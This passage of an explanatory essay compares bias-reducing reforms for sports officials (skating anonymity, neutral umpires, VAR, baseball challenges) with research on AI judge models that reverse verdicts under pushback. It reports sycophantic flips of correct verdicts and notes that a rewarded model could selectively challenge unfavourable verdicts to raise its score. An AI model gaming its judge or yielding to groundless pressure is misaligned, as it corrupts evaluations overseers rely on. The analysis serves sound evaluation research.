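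Zitzewitz found that a compatriot judge raised only the scores that depend on judgement. The judge's presence made no difference to parts of the new scoring system that leave little to opinion, such as the difficulty of the planned jumps and the deductions for falls. This suggests that the higher scores don't come from skaters performing better when a compatriot is watching.

Zitzewitz's explanation is that anonymity made it harder for federations to check whether a judge had kept a bargain, but also stopped journalists, researchers and fans from comparing her scores with those of the rest of the panel. A judge who favoured her own country out of patriotism, without any bargain, now ran less risk of exposure. The Skating Union promised to monitor judges itself, but outsiders could not see whether it did this well.

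Vote trading may have continued too. Under the new system, skaters scored slightly higher when a compatriot was judging a *different* event at the same competition. The gain was about a quarter of what they got from a compatriot on their own panel.

The reform also left the national federations in charge of choosing judges. Zitzewitz's earlier research had found that they tended to pick judges with the strongest records of national bias, while the central body that chose ski jumping judges picked those with the weakest. In Good Authority's *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, he says that ski jumping judges undo each other's biases and figure skating judges reinforce them. With anonymous scores, a skating judge who wanted to judge at another Olympics still had to please her federation.

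The main weakness of the skating evidence is that it has no comparison group. Skating introduced anonymous judging together with larger panels and a rule that discarded some scores at random, so these other changes may have affected the result. Skating may now offer a second test, because individual judges' scores were available again by late 2016. *Judges' Nationality Bias In 2017 World Figure Skating Championships* (Jin and Ding, 2019), a small student project, used these scores, but nobody seems to have compared the compatriot advantage just before and just after anonymity ended.

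Evidence from other settings is mixed on whether publicity reduces bias. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a study in which racial bias among American basketball referees disappeared after the media reported on it. They also cite studies in which awareness of a bias had no effect.

### How strong is the case for each?

Neutral appointment has the best support. Two studies of cricket found less bias when neutral umpires came in, and one of them found that a neutral colleague also improved the home umpire's decisions. But Ringrose's null result, the persistent home bias in the Champions League and the fair conduct of home umpires during the pandemic limit how far we can generalise. Neutral appointment seems to help when the official has a tie to one side and nobody is watching him closely, but it doesn't remedy pressure from a crowd or a club.

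Salaries come second, as part of a package with supervision. Of the two leagues compared, bias fell only in the one that changed its contracts, but the comparison uses just two seasons and can't show that the money mattered. Running tracks between the pitch and the stands come third. Penalty decisions are more accurate in stadiums that have them, but in ordinary matches the tracks made no visible difference to home bias in added time.

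Anonymity comes last, because the only clear test found no benefit and a possible increase in bias. That is weak evidence of harm, but anonymity also makes any remaining bias harder to detect, so those who want to use it should have to show that it helps. An organisation could try to protect its judges by hiding their scores from the parties who might punish them and showing the scores to independent reviewers. The skating reform didn't test that arrangement, because it hid the scores from the public and left the checking to the organisation that ran the sport.

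## Does it help to limit appeals or move the decision out of earshot?

Neutral umpires and salaried referees still make their decisions at the ground, where players and spectators can pressure them. Football and baseball have also moved part of the decision to an official in a video room or to a set of cameras. The two sports differ in who makes the final decision and who may request a review.

### Video review returns the decision to the pitch

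Football's lawmakers added the video assistant referee, or VAR, to the laws in 2018, a season after the top German and Italian leagues began using one. *Monitoring experts* (Holder, Ehrmann and König, 2021) describes the procedure. The referee on the pitch makes his call as usual, while the VAR checks it on video. The VAR may intervene only over goals, penalties, straight red cards (those not resulting from a second yellow) and cases where the referee has punished the wrong player. If the VAR sees a clear mistake, he tells the referee through a headset. The referee can take the advice or watch the incident on a screen beside the pitch, and then makes the final ruling.

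Players can't argue with the VAR, but they can argue with the referee, who decides whether to follow the VAR's advice and looks at the screen in front of the crowd. *Football's VAR likely subject to proximity bias says Bradford psychologist*, from the University of Bradford, reports on 1,520 Premier League matches from 2021/22 to 2024/25. Referees went to the screen 250 times and reversed their decision 95% of the time. Of the 12 decisions they kept, nine favoured the home team.

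Nine out of 12 is weak evidence at best, because nine or more would favour the home team about 7% of the time even if kept decisions were equally likely to favour either side. We would also need to know how many of the 250 original decisions favoured the home team. The 95% is also hard to interpret. A referee usually goes to the screen because a colleague thinks he has made a clear mistake, so he should change his mind most of the time. He may also find it awkward to overrule the colleague, which would be another kind of conformity.

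### Fewer mistakes, but much the same home bias

Video review corrects mistakes. It raised the accuracy of referees' decisions from 92.1% to 98.3%, according to research by Spitz and colleagues summarised in *Does video assistant referee technology change the magnitude and direction of home* (Işın and Yi, 2024). The German football association counted 82 wrong decisions that video review prevented in the top division in 2018/19, or about one every four matches.

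The evidence on home bias is less encouraging, although two studies found a large fall. Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), in *Does the Video Assistant Referee (VAR) mitigate referee bias on professional football?*, compared the three seasons before Brazil's top division adopted video review in 2019 with the three seasons after. Visiting teams received 0.39 more yellow cards per match than home teams before the change and 0.06 more after it. Dufner, Schütz and Hill (2023), in *The introduction of the video assistant referee*, examined the four seasons on either side of the change in Germany. According to Işın and Yi, they found a home advantage in points, goals and yellow cards before it and none after.

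But in both countries the later seasons include the pandemic. The fall in Brazil, a third of a yellow card, is the same size as the swing that empty stadiums produced in Europe, and the Brazilian study lists no adjustment for the crowd. The German study covers all 2,448 matches from eight seasons, so it must include those played behind closed doors. VARs also don't review ordinary yellow cards, so any effect VAR has on them would have to be indirect.

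Studies without closed-door matches found almost no change in home advantage after video review was introduced. Işın and Yi left out 492 closed-door matches and compared 918 Turkish matches before video review with 920 after. Visitors received 0.17 more yellow cards than home teams before and 0.14 more after, and home teams' lead in penalties stayed at 0.06 per match. In *Video assistant referee and home field advantage* (2025), Abbate, Cross and Uhrig studied the top leagues of 16 countries from 2009 to 2019. These leagues adopted video review at different times, so the economists could compare leagues that had it with leagues that didn't yet, which helps to separate its effect from general trends in football. They found a negligible effect on home advantage, although total yellow cards fell. In *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage* (2024), Rogerson, Knight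 and colleagues pooled 9,076 matches from 20 competitions and also found no fall in home advantage.

Home advantage is an imprecise measure of referee bias, since most of it seems to have other causes. Holder and colleagues examined the decisions themselves in 2,744 German and Italian matches, from two seasons before the leagues introduced VARs and two after. Home teams received more penalties than visitors in all four seasons, and VARs intervened about equally often for each side. Holder's team infers that home teams earn their extra penalties by attacking more. Visitors received a disproportionate share of red cards. In the first season with VARs, they corrected more of the red-card decisions in the visitors' favour, but this didn't recur in the second, when VARs intervened over only nine red cards.

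The study also found that referees left more decisions to the VAR. They gave over 25% fewer penalties and over 30% fewer red cards on their own initiative, while the totals after review stayed about the same. Perhaps they would rather wait for help on a doubtful call than have a colleague correct them in public.

### Why accuracy can rise without fairness

Video review did so little for home bias partly because the VAR doesn't check yellow cards or added time, where the evidence of bias is best. The decisions the VAR does check may have had little bias to remove. Cohen and colleagues found that, before video review, German referees' mistakes over goals and penalties were evenly split between home and visiting teams. In *No home team bias in elite football referees*, Carrington, Adie and Oxenham (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the correctness of Premier League decisions.

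A high threshold for intervention can also leave the effects of pressure uncorrected. Under the Premier League's *PGMO Guidance Handbook* (2025), the "Referee's Call" stands unless the VAR considers it a clear and obvious error. In the model from the opening section, moderate pressure changed only the verdicts where the evidence $e$ was between −1 and 0. Suppose the VAR reverses a call only when the evidence against it is stronger than 3. He would correct a referee who missed an obvious handball, but he would leave alone every call that pressure changed. With a lower threshold, he would catch some of those calls but interrupt play much more often.

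This also weakens what Holder and colleagues infer from penalties. If VARs correct only clear errors, they could intervene equally often for both teams while referees still favored the home team on close calls.

Holder's team hoped that a referee who knew he was being watched might become fairer in other decisions, so they also tested added time. In Italian matches with a penalty or a red card, added time fell by 8.6 seconds for each goal the score moved in the home team's favour. Referees therefore added about 17 seconds more when the home team was one goal behind than when it was one goal ahead, although the text of the study gives this gap as 8.6 seconds. After the introduction of video review, the estimate was 1.4 seconds per goal, and Holder and colleagues say the bias no longer existed. But that estimate has a standard error of 9.3 seconds, so the bias could have stayed the same or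 doubled. The German matches showed no home bias in either period.

European football had earlier tried adding officials instead of cameras. Albanese, Baert and Verstraeten (2020), in *Twelve eyes see more than eight*, studied the Champions League and Europa League, which introduced extra assistant referees around 2010. To test for crowd pressure, they checked whether home teams got more yellow cards in grounds with a running track, where the crowd sits farther from the pitch. Home teams did before the change but not after, and they conclude that the bias disappeared. For home teams' cards, however, the difference between the two periods is only 1.5 times its standard error. The extra officials also worked in front of the same crowd.

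### Two challenges for each team

In the 2026 season, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ball and strike calls. Under the Automated Ball-Strike Challenge System, the umpire still calls every ball and strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can dispute a call, and measurements from cameras that track the ball determine the result. Managers, coaches and other players are not allowed to be involved, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site.

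Each team starts with two challenges and loses only those that fail, so after two failures it can't appeal again in the first nine innings. In extra innings, a team with no challenges left gets one for each inning, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

The system replaces the umpire's sense of the strike zone with fixed numbers. The zone is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, that is about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. According to Baseball Savant, the cameras measure the ball above the middle of the plate. Neither the pitcher's reputation nor anyone's complaints affect the measurement.

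Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 54% of them, according to the Associated Press article *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The table compares the whole season with Baseball Reference's count after the first 4,452 challenges.

| Who challenged | Won by mid-season | Won over the whole season |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 59.4% | 59% |
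| Batters | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 53.3% | 54% |

Catchers probably do best because they crouch behind the plate and watch every pitch arrive. Pitchers watch from about 60 feet away and rarely challenge. Batters seem to have improved with practice, and the Associated Press's *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) found that they were even more successful in the playoffs. Yankees manager Aaron Boone compared knowing when to challenge to "a new muscle".

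Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54% overturn rate overstates how often umpires are wrong. In the 2010s games that Guérette studied, umpires were wrong on about 7% of called pitches, or roughly ten per game. Challenges in 2026 corrected 2.3 calls per game. The comparison is rough because umpires have improved since the 2010s and the strike zone has changed slightly, but most of their errors probably still go uncorrected.

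Nobody seems to have tested yet whether the system made umpires less biased. Correcting a call removes any favour to a star pitcher on that pitch, but the umpire may still favour him on pitches that nobody challenges. The cameras track those pitches too, so researchers could check whether umpires' original calls in 2026 still gave stars a larger strike zone.

### What a failed appeal costs

A footballer who protests to the referee loses little if he avoids a yellow card, so he has a reason to protest whether or not he is right. The referee therefore learns little from the protest. A baseball player who challenges a call, by contrast, risks losing something.

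The following sketch is an illustration. Let $p$ be the chance that the call was wrong, $G$ what the team gains from a reversal and $V$ the value of the challenge it loses if the appeal fails. On average, the team benefits from an appeal when $pG > (1-p)V$, or

$$p > \frac{V}{G+V}.$$

If a player loses nothing by protesting, $V$ is zero and any chance of success is enough to justify a protest. If losing the challenge would hurt as much as winning would help, he should appeal only when he is more than 50% sure. The first-season figures fit such a filter, since challenged calls were wrong 54% of the time and ordinary calls far less often. The filter should weaken late in the game, when an unused challenge will soon be worthless and a team loses little by making a doubtful one.

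Limiting appeals wouldn't by itself stop an umpire from giving way, because a team could use its two appeals to shout at him. Baseball also has a tracking system decide the appeal instead of the umpire. A football referee who listens to a protest is being asked to admit a mistake in front of the people who want him to. He may be too stubborn to correct a real mistake or too anxious to stand by a good decision. The tracking system didn't make the original call, and its result doesn't depend on how angry the catcher is.

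Such an appeal works only where a measurement can settle the question. Cameras can locate a ball to within a fraction of an inch, but no instrument can measure whether a tackle was reckless. When football's video assistant referee reviews a tackle, he can only offer a second opinion, which may be why the rules require him to defer to the on-field referee.

A limit on appeals also blocks some good ones, because a team that has lost two appeals cannot challenge a later wrong call, however obvious. The system also rewards teams for being good at appealing. By the league's estimate, the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs from challenges over the season and Cleveland lost 13.4. Those runs depend partly on judging when to appeal, a skill separate from pitching and hitting.

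### What replay did to arguments

In 2014 baseball had already begun to let teams challenge many other umpiring decisions on video, including calls on the bases, where the usual question is whether a runner arrived before the ball. Teams still couldn't challenge balls and strikes. *Ejections Through the Years and the Impact of Expanded Replay* examines what happened to the arguments, using records of 18,554 ejections from 1889 to 2021 held by Retrosheet, a volunteer archive. The paper's author predicted that ejections would fall for calls on the bases but not for balls and strikes.

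Calls on the bases caused 4,428 ejections over the whole period, but never more than seven a year in the eight seasons after the change. In 2019 they caused one ejection, compared with 150 over balls and strikes. The same umpires and teams were involved in both kinds of dispute, so a general improvement in manners can't explain the difference. People also didn't just start arguing about the replay ruling instead, which accounts for only 76 ejections in the whole database.

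Replay review introduced a penalty as well as an appeal, because anyone who argues about a replay decision can be ejected. But the penalty alone probably wouldn't have reduced arguing. Baseball's rules also forbid players and managers to leave their positions to argue about balls and strikes, yet ejections over those calls rose fairly steadily for half a century. People seem to stop arguing when they have a better way to get a bad call reversed.

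If so, the new challenge system should reduce ejections over balls and strikes, though perhaps by less. Teams can run out of challenges, and pitch tracking can't settle whether a batter swung, a dispute that led to 553 ejections in the Retrosheet data. Managers can't challenge at all, and since about 2003 umpires have ejected them roughly as often as players. In the first week of the 2026 season, an umpire ejected a manager in a dispute over the system, according to The Lead's *How did MLB's first week of ABS challenge system go*, and another early controversy was about the timing of challenges. The Retrosheet paper's data end in 2021, so they can't show what happened over the full 2026 season.

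The number of ejections measures how people behave towards umpires, not whether umpires decide fairly. Guérette found that calls shifted towards a team after an ejection over the strike zone. Fewer ejections might therefore mean fewer such shifts, but the Retrosheet data don't show whether this happens.

Football's limits on dissent raise the same problem. Under captain-only guidance, only the captain may approach the referee to discuss a decision. Some competitions also use temporary dismissals, which send a player off for ten minutes if he protests too much. Fewer protests would show that such rules change players' behaviour, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also change referees' decisions. That would require comparing cards, penalties or added time before and after a league adopted the rules, preferably alongside a similar league that did not.

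These rules may have only a small effect. A captain can be as persuasive as a crowd of players, and he may be the famous player the referee least wants to offend. Neither rule addresses conformity, since a referee can anticipate the reaction to an unpopular decision without hearing from anyone. Unlike a challenge system, they also give a wronged team no other way to get a mistake corrected.

### Counting the lost minutes

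Added time is a quantity, so it should be easier than a yellow card to decide without the referee. So far, football authorities have mostly asked referees to count it more accurately. FIFA, the world governing body, wanted the ball in play for longer at the 2022 World Cup, and second halves ran over by more than seven minutes, compared with about four in the leagues Békés and colleagues had studied.

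Referees did not time the longer matches consistently. The Irish Examiner's *World Cup referees add on much more stoppage time in second half* reports that referees at the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship added almost 200 seconds more to second halves than to first halves. Second halves contain more stoppages, but after allowing for the major ones, Butler and colleagues still found up to two minutes they couldn't explain. Referees at the World Cup also cut first halves short when the score was close. In Dawn's *Football's Wasted Time*, the researchers suggest that these patterns were stronger at the World Cup because of FIFA's drive for more playing time. If they are right, stricter counting increased the time referees could add without reducing their freedom to decide who got it.

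These tournaments can't show whether stricter counting reduced home bias, because nearly all the teams were playing away from home. The 13-second gap that Békés and colleagues measured comes from seasons before 2022. Böttger and Vischer studied matches up to 2023/24 and found that close second halves ran longer whichever team was ahead, but they combined ten seasons, so their result doesn't show whether home bias changed after 2022. *Additional time error in association football is associated with interruption type* covers a single later season, 2022/23, in Germany's top division. It found that referees added 2 minutes 10 seconds less than the stoppages warranted. They made some allowance for injuries, substitutions and video reviews but hardly any for goal celebrations, which the rules also require them to count. The slight home bias in that season suggests that stricter counting had not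 removed the problem, although the study has no earlier season for comparison.

A stopped clock would go further, because the referee would have no added time to award. A timekeeper would stop the clock whenever play stopped, and the half would end when it ran out. The University of Stirling presents this as a proposal that follows from Butler's results, not as something the researchers tested. Békés and colleagues counted 21 minutes of interruptions in an average second half of about 49 minutes, so 28 minutes on a stopped clock would keep the half about as long as it is now.

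If the clock stopped whenever play did, a referee couldn't give a losing home team 13 extra seconds, and the visitors would gain nothing by wasting time. The referee would still decide what counts as a foul and who gets a card. Basketball has always stopped its clock, yet Pelechrinis found that its referees' calls favoured the home team.

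## Do AI judges change their verdicts when a model argues back?

A judge model, unlike baseball's tracking cameras, runs on a system built for conversation, so anyone who can send it messages can dispute its verdict. Researchers can challenge a verdict, then restart the conversation from that verdict and try a different challenge.

### Nine judges under pressure

The broadest test is *Jagged Judges*, which researchers at Meta published in August 2026. They gave 14 judging tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models decided, for example, whether another model's answer was safe, whether a statement was toxic, or whether a person or a machine had written a text. In half of the tasks they chose between two verdicts, and in the other half they gave a score from 1 to 5.

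Each judge first gave a baseline verdict. The researchers then tried changes that should make no difference, such as repeating the prompt, adding random characters or swapping the order of two arguments. Separately, they challenged the judge, using scripts to express doubt, argue for the opposite verdict, or claim that an expert or several reviewers disagreed. In the longest tests, they challenged the judge for ten turns, using either the scripts or a second model that read the conversation and wrote a new argument each time.

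Meaningless variation changed 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. In the main results, scripted pushback changed 25 to 71% of verdicts, and the model that adapted its arguments changed 62 to 91%.

The scripted range matches the results for only one kind of challenge, on tasks with two possible verdicts. Averaged across all scripts and tasks, the rate went as low as 2%. In the adaptive range, a verdict appears to count as changed if any of three persuader models changed it. Against a single persuader, judges had abandoned about half of their verdicts by the tenth turn.

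The judges also differed greatly. After one scripted challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. A judge's stability under repetition poorly predicted how it responded to pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts under meaningless variation, the fewest of the nine judges, but gave up 44% under sustained pressure, more than five of the others did. A developer who checks only that a judge is accurate and repeatable would miss this weakness.

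The answer format also affected how judges changed their verdicts. When judges chose between two verdicts, they tended to flip at the first challenge or not at all, whereas scores drifted over several turns. Flips tended to be towards the stricter verdict, such as "unsafe", while scores on the same items tended to become more lenient. If the judges had been reconsidering the evidence, the format shouldn't have affected the direction of the change, unless it had also affected their baseline verdicts.

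The researchers chose borderline items, on which scripted challenges change more verdicts. In the one dataset where they checked this, scripted challenges changed 12 to 20% of verdicts on 100 unfiltered items, compared with 18 to 29% on the borderline ones. Adaptive persuaders changed 70% on both sets. The researchers didn't run the same test on people, so we can't say whether human moderators would have changed their verdicts less often.

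### Why most flips make things worse

Five of the six datasets have correct answers. On these, 56 to 63% of flips under scripted pressure were corrupting, meaning that the judge changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and 70% were under adaptive pressure. Corrective flips clearly outnumbered corrupting ones in only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge. If a judge choosing between two verdicts changes half of its verdicts, and 70% of the changes are corrupting, it loses 35 right verdicts and gains 15 in every hundred cases, so its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points.

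If a judge is mostly right to begin with, even random flips would mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones. These shares therefore don't prove that judges can't tell a good objection from a bad one.

Dutta and Moharir's June 2026 study gives enough detail to work this out. Its judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024, so the flip rates may not apply to current models. The study counted a verdict as right if it agreed with a recorded human preference, which was available for 86 of the 100 pairs of answers. The table applies the study's rates to 100 verdicts.

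| Baseline verdict | Number | Flip rate | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 45% | 30.6 |
| Wrong | 32 | 54% | 17.3 |
| All | 100 | 48% | 47.9 |

Of the 47.9 flips, 30.6 (64%) were harmful. Wrong verdicts were more likely to flip than right ones, but there were fewer than half as many wrong verdicts to begin with. After the challenges, about 55 of the 100 verdicts would be right, down from 68.

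More generally, let $a$ be the share of baseline verdicts that are right, $f_r$ the flip rate of right verdicts and $f_w$ that of wrong ones. The harmful share of flips is

$$h = \frac{a f_r}{a f_r + (1-a) f_w}.$$

Indiscriminate challenges improve accuracy only if $f_w/f_r$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, a threshold that rises with the judge's accuracy. For a judge that is right 68% of the time, wrong verdicts would have to flip 2.1 times as readily as right ones, but in this study they flipped only 1.2 times as readily. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, wrong verdicts would have to flip nine times as readily.

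Baseball's challenge system eases this problem because the penalty for a failed appeal discourages teams from disputing correct calls. In the AI experiments, the researchers challenged every verdict, including correct ones. The 45% flip rate for correct verdicts therefore measures the effect of groundless complaints, which Guérette's study of umpires did not measure.

Whether most flips are corrective or corrupting can depend on how many of the original answers were right. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model another model's reasoning for a different answer, as if it came from a user. They selected the cases so that about half of the original answers were right. The models gave up 45% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones, so about 60% of flips were corrective. If 68% of the original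 answers had been right, the same flip rates would have made 59% of the flips corrupting.

The figures from *Jagged Judges* need the same caution. If its judges were right 75% of the time before any challenge, and 60% of their changes went from right to wrong, they would have changed wrong verdicts at twice the rate of right ones. The pressure would still have lowered their accuracy, but they would not have been changing verdicts at random.

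Kim and Khashabi also tested whether the way a model receives an argument affects its verdict. When the model saw its own answer and the rival answer side by side and had to pick the more accurate one, it chose the rival 44% of the time. When the same argument came as a user's objection, it switched 56% of the time. Pressure best explains the 12-point difference. Seven of the eight models showed this pattern, and GPT-4o mini showed the reverse.

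Timing may matter similarly when a judge hears what other people think. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added irrelevant cues to the material that judges compared, but did not argue with them. One cue, a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, did not bias any of the five conversational models from 2026, by the researchers' threshold. In *Jagged Judges*, claims of disagreement did change verdicts, but those claims came after the judge had ruled and included arguments, and the judges were older models.

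### Following the challenger or just changing its mind

Dutta and Moharir's judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. In the main experiment, the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected, and the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. This design can't distinguish a judge that follows the challenger from one that changes its mind whenever someone questions it, because both would switch to the other answer.

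The researchers therefore ran a balanced version, choosing the answer each challenge would favour without regard to the original verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the judge's own choice. The judges reversed only 19% of their verdicts and were no more likely to pick the favoured answer than after a neutral request.

Part of the drop is expected, because a judge has no obvious reason to reverse when the challenger agrees with it. If the judges had reversed 49% of the time when the challenger opposed them and never when it supported them, the balanced design would have produced about 24% reversals. But the judges would then have ended up with the answer the challenger favoured 75% of the time, and the actual figure was 49%.

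If the neutral request again left verdicts unchanged, we can calculate from the published figures that the judges reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenge opposed them and about 21% when it agreed with them. The judges seem to have reacted to being questioned, whichever side the challenger took. It is unclear why opposing challenges reversed 49% of verdicts in the main experiment, but differences in how the two experiments worded their challenges might explain the gap.

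The lack of steering is only partly reassuring, because a model that can choose which verdicts to challenge doesn't need to steer the judge to raise its score. When there are only two possible verdicts, any reversal of an unfavourable one helps the model. If it challenged only those, it would gain even from a judge that reversed its verdicts at random.

Some reversals did not last. In a separate run with three successive challenges of different kinds, 10% of verdicts differed from the baseline after one challenge, 39% after two and 19% after all three. After a reversal, the judges also tended to give new reasons instead of correcting their old ones. The researchers interpret this as rationalisation, which is plausible, but a judge that had noticed a real mistake would also need new reasons.

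### What a single flip rate hides

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, examined the causes of such rates in eleven models. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user.) They tested the models' own answers to questions, not their verdicts on other models' work, but the method suits judges too. They replayed a question and the model's committed answer with and without one line of pushback. They did this about 760,000 times and took the difference in flip rates as the effect of the pushback.

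In a test on 240 short moral dilemmas, the user pushed back either by stating the opposite opinion or by disputing the answer without offering another. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user stated an opinion and 5 points more often when the user disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. The two kinds of pushback produced almost unrelated rankings of ten models, although different versions of the same kind produced similar rankings. A developer who uses one kind of test to pick the most robust judge may therefore find that it readily changes its verdicts under another kind.

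A flip rate also doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to pressure. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback, but in 70 to 91% under four of the six politely worded challenges. When it did so, it ended with the right answer at least 84% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it was about 16 percentage points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

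This suggests that it matters whether a judge checks the case again before changing its verdict. But a written argument can also make a mistake harder to correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held on to an answer more firmly when the researchers supplied a full derivation with it than when they supplied the answer alone. This happened with a correct derivation and, under some challenges, with a flawed one. The benefit of correct derivations was no longer clear on new problems.

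A low flip rate can therefore be a sign of stubbornness. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate persuasive writing on its rhetoric alone. The models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs above a well-made argument against it. A judge like that might reject a bad objection only because it disagrees with the conclusion, and it would reject a good one for the same reason.

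### Split votes as a warning sign

A judge's stated confidence is little help to a developer trying to predict which verdicts will be reversed. Dutta and Moharir's judges reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in every case, including those they later reversed. Disagreement between the two judges was a better predictor. The flip rate was 43% for the 83 pairs of answers on which they had originally agreed and 75% for the 17 on which they had disagreed.

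*Jagged Judges* compared three possible warning signs that a judge would flip its verdict when challenged. The best was a split vote among the nine judges before any challenge. Judges flipped less often when the majority was larger, with an average correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.42 for how consistently a judge answered when asked again, and 0.37 for whether its verdict stayed the same when the arguments were reordered.

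Split votes probably work because they reveal how close a case is. A judge asked the same question several times at its least random setting will mostly give the same verdict, even if it only narrowly favored that verdict. Judges with different training weigh the same evidence slightly differently, which is enough to split their votes only when the case is close.

The model from the opening section can illustrate this. Suppose each judge sees the true evidence $e$ plus its own error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The right verdict is the one for positive $e$. Each judge then faces pressure of strength 1 against whatever verdict it gives.

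| Strength of the evidence | Typical vote of nine judges | Verdicts that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 to 3 | 62% |
| 2 | 9 to 0 | 16% |

When the evidence is weak, the pressure flips 55% of right verdicts and 78% of wrong ones, and 61% of all flips turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The pressure in this model contains no information, and the judges cannot recognise a good argument. Wrong verdicts still flip more readily because the judges who gave them were, on average, nearer to the dividing line. So when wrong verdicts flip more often in an experiment, as they did for Dutta and Moharir, this doesn't by itself show that the judge recognised its mistakes. Kim and Khashabi have better evidence that judges can recognise good arguments. They had a separate model grade the arguments, and those that succeeded tended to be better reasoned than those that failed.

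Several other results support the prediction that pressure acts mainly on close calls. In Huang and Zhang's moral dilemmas, a mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger when the model's repeated answers had been divided than when they had all agreed. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of verdicts to which the model had assigned a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This tests the prediction more directly than football data can, because match records don't show how close a referee was to deciding the other way.

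Disagreement among human annotators also helps predict which verdicts will change. In one of the safety datasets from *Jagged Judges*, a scripted challenge changed 27% of verdicts on items where the annotators had been unanimous and 37% where they had been split.

But judges also change their verdicts on clear cases. The 27% on unanimous items is still high, and the adaptive persuaders flipped as many verdicts on ordinary items as on borderline ones. In Huang and Zhang's study, about half of the total effect on the three models most swayed by opinions came from dilemmas on which the model's answer had never varied. Each of those answers was harder to change, but there were many more of them. Lukassen and colleagues also found that some cues, including an emotional tone, flipped even confident verdicts. A judge may treat tone as part of an answer's quality, in which case the cue changes how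 the judge interprets the evidence and doesn't just tip a close call.

A unanimous verdict is less likely to flip than a split one, so a developer could use split votes to decide which cases need a second look, perhaps from a person. This requires several judges for every case, and it won't reveal mistakes that all of them make. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of rubric grading in which conversational judges gave the same wrong answer as one decision model on about 96% of its most confident errors.

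### Who was doing the arguing

None of these experiments made a policy model defend its own work to a judge whose verdict would affect the model's reward. The closest case is in peer review. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had two AI models review real papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers gave way to confident replies that were made on the authors' behalf but contained no evidence. The replies were an experimental treatment, so no author, human or AI, was actually trying to get a paper accepted.

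| Study | What the model under challenge was doing | Where the challenge came from |
|---|---|---|
| *Jagged Judges* | Judging texts and other models' answers | Scripts, or a separate model with instructions to change the verdict |
| Dutta and Moharir | Choosing the better of two answers | Scripts |
| Kim and Khashabi | Defending its own answer | A rival model's reasoning, presented as a user's |
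| Huang and Zhang | Defending its own answer | Scripts |
| Wang and colleagues | Reviewing research papers | Prepared replies on the authors' side |

The rival models in Kim and Khashabi's study argued for their own answers, but they wrote their reasoning before any dispute began and weren't trying to persuade anyone. The persuaders in *Jagged Judges* were trying to persuade but had no stake in the result. A policy model rewarded for changing verdicts might learn to argue more effectively than either group.

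A judge may change its verdict more or less often when the persuader is the same model. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its verdicts when it argued with itself and 47% when it argued with other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 19% when it argued with itself and 36% when it argued with other companies' models. A developer who has a model judge its own answers would therefore need to test that model in both roles.

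*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) offers a partial comparison with people. It examined how human reviewers changed their scores after authors replied. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, while vague or evasive replies tended to leave scores unchanged, so people may be better than the AI reviewers at ignoring empty replies. But agreeing or disagreeing with the reviewer without giving reasons was also associated with higher scores. Authors also chose their own replies, and those with stronger papers may have had more evidence to offer.

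How much this matters depends on whether the judge accepts replies. Most AI judges today give one verdict and receive no reply, and a monitor that doesn't read the agent's explanations avoids much of the problem. Replies matter if, for example, a website lets users or their AI agents appeal an automated moderation decision.

Legal scholars have long recognised that refusing to hear objections also does harm. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge is bad if they never respond to a good argument or always side with the better advocate. They tested AI judges on 15 appeal cases in which the human judges had disagreed. These cases have no agreed right answer, so changed verdicts can't be classed as corrective or corrupting. Suttle and Lillis instead had stronger and weaker AI advocates argue each side, and measured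 how far the verdict depended on who was arguing.

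## When does argument from models help the judge, and when does training teach them to persuade?

A judge that ignores every reply can't be talked out of a correct verdict, but it has to find every mistake by itself. That is a serious weakness when it has less knowledge than the model it judges. Letting models argue can help because a second model, as able as the first, may point out a mistake, so the judge only has to check it.

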